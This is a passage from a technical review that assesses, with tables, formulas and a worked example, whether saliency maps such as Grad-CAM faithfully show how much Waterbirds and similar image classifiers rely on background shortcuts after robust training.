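| Park and colleagues | ERM, group DRO, SCER | 69.1%, 78.6%, 91.2% | Examples, selection not described | All |
| Ghaznavi and colleagues | ERM, AFR, LFR | 71.3%, about 77%, 86.9% | Examples, selection not described | Last |
| Mitchell and colleagues | ERM, ULE | 60.0%, 89.0% | Random selection, plus four columns of failures | Last |
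| Venkataramani and colleagues | ERM, CFA | 74%, 93% | "A few random" examples | All but the last |
| Ghosal and Li | SSA, PG-DRO | 89.0%, 91.0% | "Few representative examples" | All |

In every comparison, the model with the higher worst-group accuracy has more of its heat on the bird. This pattern holds across methods that change the features, the last layer or both, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training procedure. But all five papers describe the maps only in words, and each uses them to promote its own method. A handful of pictures, some of them chosen by the researchers, can't show how much heat moves on an average image.

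### Attention-IoU: a score for the whole test set

Serianni and colleagues use a score instead of pictures. Their score, Attention-IoU, measures how well a Grad-CAM map overlaps with the bird mask, and they average it over the whole test set. It is based on intersection over union, a common measure of overlap between two outlined regions. The ordinary version would require choosing a threshold to give the heat map an outline, but Attention-IoU uses the heat values directly.

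The calculation first shrinks the mask to the size of the Grad-CAM grid. It then rescales the map and the mask so that the values in each sum to one. With $\hat M_1$ for the rescaled map, $\hat M_2$ for the rescaled mask and $ij$ for a cell of the grid, the score is

$$\text{A-IoU} = \frac{\sum_{ij} (\hat M_1)_{ij} (\hat M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} \left(\frac{(\hat M_1)_{ij} + (\hat M_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}.$$

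The numerator is large when the map's heat falls inside the mask, and the denominator serves as the union. The score is 1 when the map and mask are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Multiplying all the heat by a constant doesn't change the score, which matters when models have logits of different scales.

For example, in a grid of four cells with the bird in one of them, a map with 40% of its heat on the bird and 20% on each other cell has a numerator of 0.4. The average of map and mask is 0.7 on the bird and 0.1 elsewhere, so the denominator is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the score is 0.77. A map with equal heat in all four cells scores 0.57, even though it is no hotter on the bird than elsewhere.

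Serianni and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50% to 100% of the training images. On each version, they trained 20 ResNet-18 networks, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights and using ordinary ERM for 10 epochs. The test images kept the usual even split between backgrounds.

| Correlation in training | Bird-mask score | Worst-group accuracy |
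|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.10 |

The ranges are standard deviations over the 20 models. The difference in mask score is ten times the larger standard deviation, so the score reliably distinguishes models at one extreme from models at the other. As the correlation rises, the bird-mask score falls and the background-mask score rises. Serianni and colleagues repeated the experiment with EfficientNetV2-S, a different convolutional architecture, using ten models per correlation level, and found a very similar pattern. These results are much stronger evidence than a gallery, because nobody chose the images and the results don't depend on a single training run.

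They go further and write that the fall in the mask score "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in worst-group accuracy. Their own figures contradict this. The mask score falls by 0.30 from 0.72, or 42%, while worst-group accuracy falls by 0.60 from 0.81, or 74%.

There was little reason to expect the sizes to agree. Worst-group accuracy can fall to zero, while a map that spreads its heat evenly over the picture still gets a substantial score. The score also rises unevenly with the amount of heat on the bird. Suppose the bird covers a fraction $f$ of the image and receives a share $p$ of the heat, with the heat spread evenly inside each region. The formula then reduces to

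$$\text{A-IoU} = \frac{4p}{(1+p)^2 + (1-p)^2 \, \frac{f}{1-f}}.$$

For a bird that covers 15% of the image, this gives:

| Share of heat on the bird | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 15% (even heat) | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1 |

Under these assumptions, a fall from 0.72 to 0.42 means that the share of heat on the bird drops from about 33% to 15%. Real heat is patchy, which lowers the score for a given share, so these shares are only illustrative. The table suggests that a score of 0.42 may reflect heat spread without regard to the bird's outline, rather than heat concentrated away from the bird. It also suggests that the score changes little once more than half of the heat is on the bird, so the score could fail to distinguish between two fairly robust models.

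The experiment also did not test group-robust training directly, because it trained all the models with ERM and varied the training data. Group reweighting also removes the correlation between bird and background, so a defender of the maps can reasonably expect similar effects. But a reweighted model still trains on only 240 distinct minority images in the standard training set, and it can memorise them. Group-robust training also mainly changes how the last layer weights the features, whereas training on different images can change the features throughout the network. Scoring ERM and group DRO models trained on the same 95% data would directly test the effect of the objective.

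Results on photographs of faces are less clear. Serianni and colleagues applied the mask score to 17 attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with labels such as "blond hair" and "wearing lipstick", and found no strong relation across attributes between the score and worst-group accuracy. They then changed how strongly two attributes were correlated with the label "male" in training, and measured the overlap between each attribute's map and the map for "male". The overlap rose and fell with the correlation for wavy hair but barely changed for blond hair.

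Serianni and colleagues attribute the blond-hair result to a hidden third factor that connects blond hair with "male" even when the labels are less correlated. The maps could also have missed a real change in the model. CelebA offers no simple way to tell which explanation is right, because a face's gender cues can't be swapped as cleanly as a background. The hidden-factor explanation assumes that the maps are reliable, and the evidence for that comes largely from the Waterbirds experiment. Even there, as Serianni and colleagues acknowledge, a map shows which part of an image a model uses, not which features it uses in that part.

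### Training methods that depend on heat maps

If heat maps contain information about a model's shortcuts, methods that use them should work better than methods that don't. *ExMap* uses them to replace background labels. It starts with an ERM model and computes a heat map of the predicted class for each validation image, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of Grad-CAM. LRP works backward from the output, dividing each neuron's share of the output among its inputs according to how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share.

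The method then clusters the heat maps. Combining an image's cluster with its bird type gives a pseudo-group, which replaces the true group in a method such as DFR or Just Train Twice. The idea is that the ERM model uses different strategies on different images, and that these strategies produce different heat maps. A natural comparison is GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters the network's internal features instead.

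| Training | Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy on foreground-only images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 76.8% | 44.2% |
| DFR | True labels | 92.1% | 64.7% |
| DFR | Clustered features (GEORGE) | 91.7% | 73.2% |
| DFR | Clustered heat maps (*ExMap*) | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | – |
| Just Train Twice | True labels | 86.7% | – |
| Just Train Twice | Clustered heat maps (*ExMap*) | 86.9% | – |

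Groups inferred from heat maps work as well as true group labels, but the DFR result is weaker evidence for the maps than it seems, because the validation set already splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds. Even random clusters would produce pseudo-groups that were about half land and half water. Equal samples from those pseudo-groups would contain almost no correlation between bird and background, so DFR could succeed even if the heat maps carried no information about the groups.

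Just Train Twice provides a better test. It reaches only 62.5% without true validation labels for tuning, but recovers the full 86.9% with *ExMap*'s pseudo-groups. Random clusters would mix easy and hard images and so would not show which settings help the worst group. This suggests that the pseudo-groups do separate the images on which the shortcut fails. CelebA is another useful check because its validation images were not rebalanced. There, heat-map groups clearly help DFR, but hardly more than feature groups do. DFR reaches 84.4% with heat-map groups and 83.3% with feature groups, compared with 86.9% with true labels and 41.1% for ERM.

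The foreground-only column is harder to interpret. *ExMap* presents it as evidence that heat-map groups reduce background reliance the most, since accuracy falls by 17.5 points without the background, compared with 53.9 points for ERM. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ERM model kept a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% on foreground-only images. The ERM model in *ExMap* averages 44.2% on such images, well below the 78% that a classifier would get on the test images by always predicting "landbird". It must misclassify many landbirds as waterbirds, perhaps because it treats the plain fill as water. The column may measure how each model responds to one particular fill more than how much it uses real scenery.

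Heat maps also don't need to be as accurate to recover groups as they do to show a fall in reliance. To recover groups, the maps from one ERM model only have to differ between images of different groups. They could differ because forests and lakes have different textures, even if the heat greatly overstated how much the model used either. *ExMap* does show that after retraining, the heat on a misclassified Waterbirds image moves to the bird and the classification becomes correct, but this is again a single example.

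MaskTune masks the hottest regions of the training images, which should help only if those regions contain the shortcut. *ExMap* lists a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% for MaskTune, which uses no group labels. That figure comes from the original MaskTune paper, where ERM reached 80.8% on the corrected dataset. The gain is therefore probably closer to 6 points than to the 10 suggested by *ExMap*'s own ERM baseline. The gain fits the view that the hot regions in ERM's saliency maps are regions the model uses. Attributing it to the maps would also require showing that masking random regions of the same size helps less.

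Venkataramani and colleagues use ERM heat maps to find the bird in each training image. Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, first divides the image into candidate regions. The method then compares each region with the ERM model's heat map and suggests one as the bird, and a person accepts or corrects the suggestion. On Waterbirds, 96% of the suggestions that people reviewed were correct.

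The 96% figure could be striking evidence, but the description leaves unclear which conclusion it supports. According to the text, ERM heat often lies on the background, so the region with the lowest score is often the bird. That makes sense if the score measures overlap, but the algorithm defines it as a Dice loss, which is normally low when two regions overlap well. If the method picks the region that overlaps least with the heat, the figure supports the claim that ERM heat avoids birds. If it picks the region that overlaps most, ERM heat usually lies on the bird, which would contradict the galleries.

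Researchers can also find the groups without heat maps. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) use a network with a tree of classification heads. After each round of training, correctly classified images go to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch, and the heads for each branch then specialise. On Waterbirds, 82% of landbirds on water end up in hard branches.

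A short calculation explains why errors work so well here. Suppose the first-round model answers according to the background except in a small fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, and the background matches the bird in a fraction $\rho$ of the training images. The share of minority images among the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this comes to 72%, although minority images make up only 5% of the training set. So a list of the model's mistakes already identifies many of the images that *ExMap* is meant to find.

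Errors don't show why a model's correct predictions are correct, though. An ERM model may classify one waterbird on water correctly because of the bird and another because of the lake, and both count as easy. A valid heat map would distinguish these cases. Maps could add the most to accuracy figures on majority images, since models classify nearly all of them correctly.

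## The case that saliency maps are a poor measure of reliance

Skeptics have evidence that saliency maps don't reliably track how much a classifier relies on the background. Some training methods make Waterbirds classifiers much more robust but hardly change their maps, though a large fall in reliance should move much of the saliency to the bird. Others move saliency to the bird but leave the classifier as dependent on the background as before.

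### Map scores and accuracy in the same models

The most direct Waterbirds results come from Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. They fine-tuned a variant of ResNet-50 with three additions to ordinary training. The first, inpainting, adds images in which a generative model paints scenery over the bird, and trains the classifier to reject the original label. The second keeps the bird and its label but replaces the scene with random noise. The third is a saliency penalty, an extra loss term that penalizes input gradients outside the bird.

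The researchers computed each model's maps with DeepLIFT-SHAP and used the bird mask to check how well the heat at each pixel predicts whether that pixel belongs to the bird. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 100 when every bird pixel is hotter than every background pixel, and a random map scores about the percentage of the image that the bird covers.

| Training | Map score, conflicting images | Accuracy, matching images | Accuracy, conflicting images | Accuracy gap |
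|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 98.4% | 76.1% | 22.3 |
| Noise backgrounds | 50.6 | 98.4% | 80.7% | 17.7 |
| Inpainting | 48.4 | 95.2% | 85.6% | 9.6 |
| All three additions | 50.2 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 4.2 |
| Weak saliency penalty | 55.0 | 98.4% | 77.6% | 20.8 |
| Strong saliency penalty | 57.7 | 97.6% | 72.4% | 25.2 |

Inpainting raised accuracy on conflicting images by 9.5 points while the map score fell slightly. The combination raised accuracy by 14.5 points and the map score by 1.4, about one standard deviation between training runs. The strong penalty produced the best map scores in the table and the worst accuracy on conflicting images. Across all the models that Chang and colleagues trained, map scores accounted for 8% of the variance in accuracy on conflicting images (R² = 0.08) and 0.4% on matching ones.

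The strong penalty probably did not make the model ignore the background. A defender of the maps could object that accuracy is only a proxy for reliance, and that the penalty may have also damaged the model's ability to recognise birds. But a model that ignored the background would do about equally well on matching and conflicting images, and under the strong penalty the gap between them grew from 22.3 to 25.2 points (last column). The combination reduced the gap by 81%, although its maps barely changed.

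A better reply applies to the inpainting model. With two classes, rejecting "waterbird" means answering "landbird", so this model learns to classify an empty lake as a landbird, even though lakes are still associated with waterbirds in the ordinary training images. It may fit both kinds of image by counting some features of the lake as evidence for "waterbird" and others as evidence against it. Their net effect would be small, but the map score ignores the sign of each pixel's contribution, so both would count as background heat. A score that kept the signs might have shown the fall in reliance.

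The study is also a limited test of group-robust training. It includes no group DRO model and no Grad-CAM maps, and each result averages only three training runs. The accuracy on conflicting images pools the two minority groups, and 78% of those images are landbirds, so it is not worst-group accuracy. The Grad-CAM score of Serianni and colleagues did fall along with worst-group accuracy, though with different models and a different scoring method.

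### Comparisons with a direct measure of reliance

In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues measured reliance directly instead of using accuracy as a proxy. They used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs and vehicles. They replaced each test image's background with one from the next class on the list and recorded how much the model's probability for that next class rose.

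| Training on ImageNet-9 | Map score, swapped backgrounds | Rise in probability of the background's class (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2 | 10.1 |
| Weak saliency penalty | 58.8 | 9.9 |
| Inpainting | 58.7 | 7.4 |
| Shuffled background pixels | 61.6 | 9.2 |
| All three additions | 61.2 | 6.8 |

Inpainting cut reliance by 27% and raised the map score by 0.5. Shuffling the background pixels cut reliance by only 9% but raised the map score by 3.4. Ranking the two models by their maps would therefore misidentify which one is less reliant. Chang and colleagues think that shuffling also made the model better at recognizing the objects, which would shift saliency to the foreground even if the background kept most of its influence.

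The maps do contain some information here. R² between map score and accuracy was 0.4 on the swapped images, well above the Waterbirds figure, and 0.16 on wildlife camera photographs from locations the model had not seen in training. The main exceptions to the trend on ImageNet-9 were models with a strong saliency penalty or with adversarially altered backgrounds, so a defender of saliency maps could fairly ask for a comparison without them. The inpainting result would still stand, because that model had no saliency penalty.

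*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found a similar problem with Grad-CAM. It used RIVAL10, a set of photographs with object outlines, and added noise to either the object or the background to measure which disturbed each model more. The models differed widely on this test, but the average overlap between Grad-CAM heat and the object was similar for all of them. The study didn't plant a shortcut, and it reduced each map to an outline at a fixed threshold, which discards differences in how hot the regions are. Still, it tested the kind of map that most Waterbirds papers print.

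### What happens when the map becomes a training target

The strong penalty in Chang and colleagues' experiment is an example of optimizing a measure until it stops measuring. Write $r_j = 1$ for pixels on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and $z_y$ for the logit of the true class. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{Sal}} = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_j (1 - r_j)\left(\partial z_y / \partial x_j\right)^2}{\sum_j (1 - r_j)}.$$

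The penalty on background gradients is small when tiny changes to individual background pixels barely affect the logit, which can happen even when the model relies on the background. Because the penalty squares each gradient, it is 100 times as large for a model that depends on 1% of the background pixels as for one that spreads the same total dependence evenly over all of them. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shifting the model's reliance from details such as tree trunks to the overall color of the scene.

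A saliency map can get a perfect score even when the classifier relies more on the background than on the bird. Suppose a bird covers 15% of an image and contributes 2 to the logit, while the background contributes 3, each spread evenly over its region. A bird pixel then has almost four times the saliency of a background pixel, so the map scores 100. Chang and colleagues did not test whether their penalized models spread their reliance on the background this way, but it would explain how the maps could improve while the accuracy gap grew.

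Penalties on maps sometimes do change a model's behavior. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, showed people the Grad-CAM map of each Waterbirds training image and asked whether the strong heat was mainly on the bird. They then fine-tuned the model to keep its heat in place on the "yes" images and move it elsewhere on the "no" images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 28.4% to 72.3%, compared with 22.5% after further training without guidance. GradMask, the penalty that Chang and colleagues adapted, reached 58.4% in the same comparison.

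This is good evidence that Grad-CAM heat has some connection to what the model uses, but weaker evidence that removing background heat removes reliance. When Lee and colleagues used only the term that moves heat away from its old position on the "no" images, worst-group accuracy reached 46.6%. With only the term that preserves heat on the "yes" images, it reached 67.4%. The starting model was also unusually weak, and 72.3% is within the range that other researchers get from ERM alone. Just Train Twice reached only 46.9% in this comparison, far below its usual result, so the setup seems to have been hard for every method.

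Lee and colleagues also got most of the gain without a loss term on saliency maps. They reached 69.0% by showing people the image patches that most activated each channel of the network's last feature layer, removing the 1,034 channels that people judged irrelevant, and refitting the final linear layer.

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives the defenders a stronger reply. Its method uses CLIP to find the part of an image that matches a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", then penalizes the classifier's input gradients elsewhere. In one experiment, the background always matched the bird in the training images, so the labels could equally well stand for birds or scenes. With bird phrases, the model's worst-group accuracy at classifying birds was 15 points above the best baseline. With phrases such as "a photo of a landscape",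 its worst-group accuracy at classifying the *scene* rose from 72.9% to about 80%. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so the guidance influenced which cue the model learned.

Petryk and colleagues also checked their models with a kind of map they had not trained on. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and records how the output changes, without using gradients. They scored these maps with the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point lies on the bird. Their method beat every baseline, but the size of its lead was a poor guide to the gain in accuracy:

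| Share of training images with matching backgrounds | Lead in pointing game | Lead in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 12.8 | 15.2 |

The lead in worst-group accuracy is five times as large in the second row, while the lead in the pointing game is only about a third larger. Each column compares the method with the strongest baseline on that measure, so the two baselines may be different models. The pointing game also scores only the hottest point in each map, so a model could pass on every image with most of the heat on the background.

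Directly supervising the classifier's Grad-CAM maps worked less well than penalizing its input gradients. With guidance from the same CLIP network, average accuracy over the two bird types on the validation images was 84.4% for Grad-CAM and 87.3% for input gradients. Accuracy on waterbirds alone was 79.0% and 85.3%, respectively. If Grad-CAM showed what a network uses more faithfully than input gradients do, one would expect supervising it to work better, although differences in tuning could also explain the result.

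### eX2L and circular evidence

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use Grad-CAM to train a classifier and then present Grad-CAM maps as evidence that the training worked. They train two networks together, one to classify the bird and one to classify the background. At each step, they compute both networks' Grad-CAM maps for the same image and penalize similarity between the maps. The idea is that if the two networks look at different places, the bird classifier can't be using the background.

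Medina and colleagues write that their heat maps "confirm that eX2L's gains stem from a conceptual shift in feature attribution". But, as with ULE, the loss shapes the maps directly, so they would differ whether or not the model had come to rely on different features. The penalty also updates both networks, so the background classifier can lower it, and separate the maps, by concentrating on one corner of the scene while the bird classifier continues to use the rest.

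Medina and colleagues reasonably prefer Grad-CAM to methods that trace edges in the image regardless of what the network has learned, because Grad-CAM maps change with the network's weights. Without that property, a map could not show the effect of training. But a map that depends on the weights can still overstate or understate how much a region matters, and training a network to produce a particular map can change the map without a matching change in how much the region matters.

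The accuracy figures give the penalty little credit. The best of five versions reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5% on Waterbirds, against 86.0% for group DRO, with three runs each and standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2. Three of the five versions scored slightly below group DRO. All five also used group reweighting, drawing training images equally from the four groups. In preliminary tests, Medina and colleagues ran the same penalties with and without this balancing:

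| Similarity penalty | Validation worst-group accuracy, random sampling | Same, group-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 53.4% | 85.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 18.1% | 85.7% |
| Soft Dice | 40.6% | 85.0% |
| Structural similarity | 18.0% | 81.6% |

The penalties did badly when the shortcut was still in the data, and nearly all of the robustness appeared with balanced sampling. If separating the maps stopped the model from using the background, the penalties should have helped most when the shortcut was present. The reported baselines do not include balanced sampling without a penalty, so they do not show how much of the robustness came from the penalties.

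The ERM baseline's scores are also oddly low. Its worst-group accuracy was 23.7%, with a standard deviation of 21.1, and its average accuracy was 62.9%, below the 78% for always answering "landbird" on the standard test images. Medina and colleagues had also changed the group proportions, so that 40% of landbirds appear on water in one of their two training environments, compared with 5% in the standard training set. This should have made the shortcut weaker than usual, so the low scores probably reflect poor training as well as background reliance. If so, differences between the ERM and eX2L maps could have several causes.

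One result in the paper supports eX2L without using maps. Medina and colleagues measured the distance between the average features of images with land and water backgrounds. It was 144 for ERM, 128 for group DRO and 20 for eX2L, and eX2L still kept the two bird types far apart. The method seems to have removed background information from the features. Group DRO removed little of it and was almost as accurate as eX2L, which is expected if group DRO works mostly through the last layer.

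Researchers can avoid circularity by evaluating a model with maps that played no part in its training. *AIM* (2025) describes a network that learns to mask parts of its own features, and reports how well several kinds of map localize the bird. On standard Waterbirds, the localization score rose from 46.2 to 76.8 with guided Grad-CAM and from 31.3 to 51.9 with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals backward. Average accuracy also rose, from 71.2% to 89.1%, on the version whose training backgrounds always match the bird type. Because both methods show better localization, the gain is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. But the methods are closely related, since guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

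### False alarms in models with a planted shortcut

The cases so far compare maps with accuracy or with a noisy estimate of reliance. Another approach is to plant a shortcut so strong that the model undoubtedly uses it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put CUB birds on a sky background and dogs on a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. When the network was then shown the backgrounds with no animal in them, it gave 97% of them the matching label, "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo forest.

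Adebayo and colleagues compared the model's saliency maps with an ideal map that has all its heat on the background, using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look (1 means identical). Input gradients scored 0.62, and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored 0.70. Two methods based on squared or variable gradients scored below 0.1. When they adjusted the ideal map to match the heat each method gave the empty background, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. They conclude that the maps do reveal the model's reliance on the background.

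This supports the defenders of saliency maps, and the images closely resemble Waterbirds, with birds from the same collection and sky scenes from the same scene dataset. But people made less use of the maps than the scores would suggest. In one study, 54 participants rated how ready a dog-breed classifier was for sale on a scale from 1 to 5. With input gradients, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal model to 2 for one with a background shortcut. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected place, but some recommended the model anyway.

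High similarity scores for a model that uses the shortcut are not enough to show that saliency maps measure reliance, because the maps might look the same for a model that doesn't use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared the two cases in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They then added the same signal to test images from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class that had carried it in training. They classified a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

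The table below shows the results for the tag. The first number in each pair is the similarity between an ideal map, with heat only on the tag, and the maps of the model that relies on the tag. The second is the same similarity for the normal model on images with the same tag. SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Saliency method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
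|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first number is higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the maps usually change in the right direction. But the change is small, given that the models in a pair are near opposite ends of the reliance scale. For input gradients on dog photographs, the maps look *more* like reliance on the tag for the model that ignores it. A person who saw only the normal model's maps would often conclude that the model had the fault. None of the methods reliably indicated that the model relied on the background blur.

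The paper's main finding is that maps don't help people discover a shortcut they haven't thought of. This matters less for Waterbirds, where the shortcut is known in advance. Adebayo and colleagues say that maps can confirm a known, visible shortcut if they are computed on images that contain it and for the class it predicts. But their study with 200 participants found only a modest benefit. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4.

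False alarms matter more for Waterbirds, because if a robust model's map still highlights a shoreline that the model ignores, the map will understate the effect of training. It is uncertain how well the two studies' numbers apply to Waterbirds. A hospital tag is small and has sharp edges, which gradient-based maps tend to highlight, while Waterbirds scenery fills most of the picture. The blur also covers the whole background, but it is much harder to see than a lake. Neither study tested Grad-CAM.

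### Group DRO maps of skin lesions

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues compared maps from ERM and group DRO models trained to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions. The photographs often contain rulers, ink marks or dark corners, which are known shortcuts for this task. They selected training images that strengthened the correlation between these artifacts and the diagnosis, and test images that reversed it. Group DRO used groups defined by the diagnosis and the combination of artifacts. The AUC, which is 0.5 at chance, was 0.58 for ERM and 0.68 for group DRO.

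The maps came from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each channel by testing its effect on the output instead of using gradients. In many cases, the ERM model's map highlighted a ruler, the group DRO model's map highlighted the lesion, and the prediction changed from wrong to correct. In others, the highlighted area shifted the opposite way, from the lesion to an artifact. Bissoto and colleagues describe these cases as "considerably less frequent" but give no counts. They say they hand-picked the examples, all malignant lesions that at least one of the models misclassified.

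A skeptic can argue from the reversed cases that a single pair of maps can suggest the opposite of what group DRO did overall. A defender can answer that the maps may be right about those images, because group DRO had not removed all reliance on artifacts. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the skin around the lesion with noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame, the ERM score rose from 0.58 to more than 0.72, and the group DRO score rose from 0.68 to 0.74. The smaller gain suggests that group DRO relied less on the surroundings but still used them. These average scores can't establish whether group DRO relied on the ruler in the images where its heat moved there. Testing that would require removing the ruler from those photographs and checking whether the prediction changed.

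## Whether a map reads the part of the network that robust training changes

The evidence for and against saliency maps comes from several kinds of map, which depend on different parts of the network. Izmailov and colleagues found that most of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds comes from how the last layer weights the features. Last-layer retraining changes only those weights. A map that leaves out the last layer can't show changes to them. Grad-CAM includes the last layer, but the steps that turn its numbers into a picture can hide how far the weight on the background has fallen.

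### Grad-CAM with average pooling and a linear last layer

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) defines its method for convolutional networks in general. In a ResNet-50, the formula reduces to a sum that contains the last layer's weights.

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at grid cell $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer's output. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 such channels on a grid of $Z = 49$ cells. The network averages each channel over the grid, and the last layer adds up the averages with a weight $w^c_k$ for each channel and a constant $b^c$, the bias. The logit for class $c$ is therefore

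$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Raising one cell of channel $k$ by a small amount raises the logit by $w^c_k / Z$ times that amount, whichever cell it is. Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is the average of these gradients over the grid, so it is also

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

Selvaraju and colleagues' main text gives the two weights as equal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps the factor $1/Z$ and notes that it disappears when the map is normalised. Dropping it, and leaving out the step that sets negative values to zero, gives what can be called the signed map:

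$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = y^c - b^c.$$

The signed map divides the logit, minus the bias, exactly among the 49 cells. This requires average pooling followed by a linear layer. If the map comes from an earlier layer, the gradients differ from cell to cell, and averaging them discards information. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers of a ResNet were much worse at distinguishing between classes.

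The derivation also gives the exact effect of last-layer retraining (DFR) on the map. With $w'$ for the refitted weights, the signed map changes by

$$M'^c_{ij} - M^c_{ij} = \sum_k \left(w'^c_k - w^c_k\right) A^k_{ij}.$$

Refitting the last layer leaves the activations $A$ unchanged, so the whole change in the map comes from the weights. If refitting gives a water channel half its old weight, its contribution to every cell halves. If the weight becomes zero, as DFR's penalty encourages for many channels, the channel drops out of the map. Input gradients and DeepLIFT-SHAP also depend on the last layer because they start from the logit, although their formulas are more complicated.

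A plain activation map shows one channel's unweighted values, so DFR does not change it. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examines activation maps together with the last-layer weights, which determine how much each channel counts. In its experiment, DFR raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55%, but the paper leaves open whether refitting removes every unwanted feature from the decision.

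### Maps that stop before the last layer

Some maps describe only the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) use one on Waterbirds in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights with an objective that packs each class's features into a compact region and spreads the classes apart. The encoder produces 128 numbers for each image, $z_1$ to $z_{128}$. A separate linear classifier, fitted to these numbers on the training images, then labels each image as waterbird or landbird.

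The classifier was right on 57.07% of landbirds on water and 10.90% of waterbirds on land. For the saliency maps, Zhou and colleagues left it out and added up the encoder's sensitivities:

$$S(u,v) = \max_{r}\, \sum_{k=1}^{128} \left| \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_{r,u,v}} \right|,$$

where $x_{r,u,v}$ is the value of colour $r$ (red, green or blue) at pixel $(u,v)$. They show the maps of one training image per class and describe them as more sensitive to background regions than to much of the bird. Together with the accuracies, they write, the maps suggest reliance on the background.

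The accuracies support that conclusion, but the maps add little evidence for it. The gradient of the classifier's logit is $\sum_k w_k \, \partial z_k / \partial x_{r,u,v}$, where $w_k$ are the classifier's weights. The encoder map replaces every weight with 1 and removes the signs of the terms, so a feature with zero weight counts as much as one that determines the prediction. Two features whose effects on the logit cancel also both add to the map.

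An encoder map is therefore identical for an ERM model and its DFR counterpart, however much refitting the last layer improves worst-group accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues' choice makes sense because their paper is about the features an objective produces rather than a particular classifier. The map is a legitimate description of what those features respond to. But features can respond strongly to scenery without the classifier depending on it, and on Waterbirds they usually do respond to scenery, even in robust models.

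### A worked example

Grad-CAM can include the right weights and still produce a misleading map, as this invented example shows. A landbird stands on water in an image that the network reduces to a 2 × 2 grid. A bird channel has the value 4 in the bird's cell and 0 in the other three, so its average is 1. A water channel has the value 0 in the bird's cell and 2 in the other three, so its average is 1.5.

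The score is the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit. The bird channel counts against "waterbird" with weight −1, and the water channel counts for it with weight $w$:

$$m = -1 + 1.5\,w.$$

With $w = 1$, the score is +0.5, and the classifier wrongly predicts "waterbird". Robust training then halves $w$ to 0.5, which reduces the background's contribution from 1.5 to 0.75. The score falls to −0.25, and the prediction is now correct.

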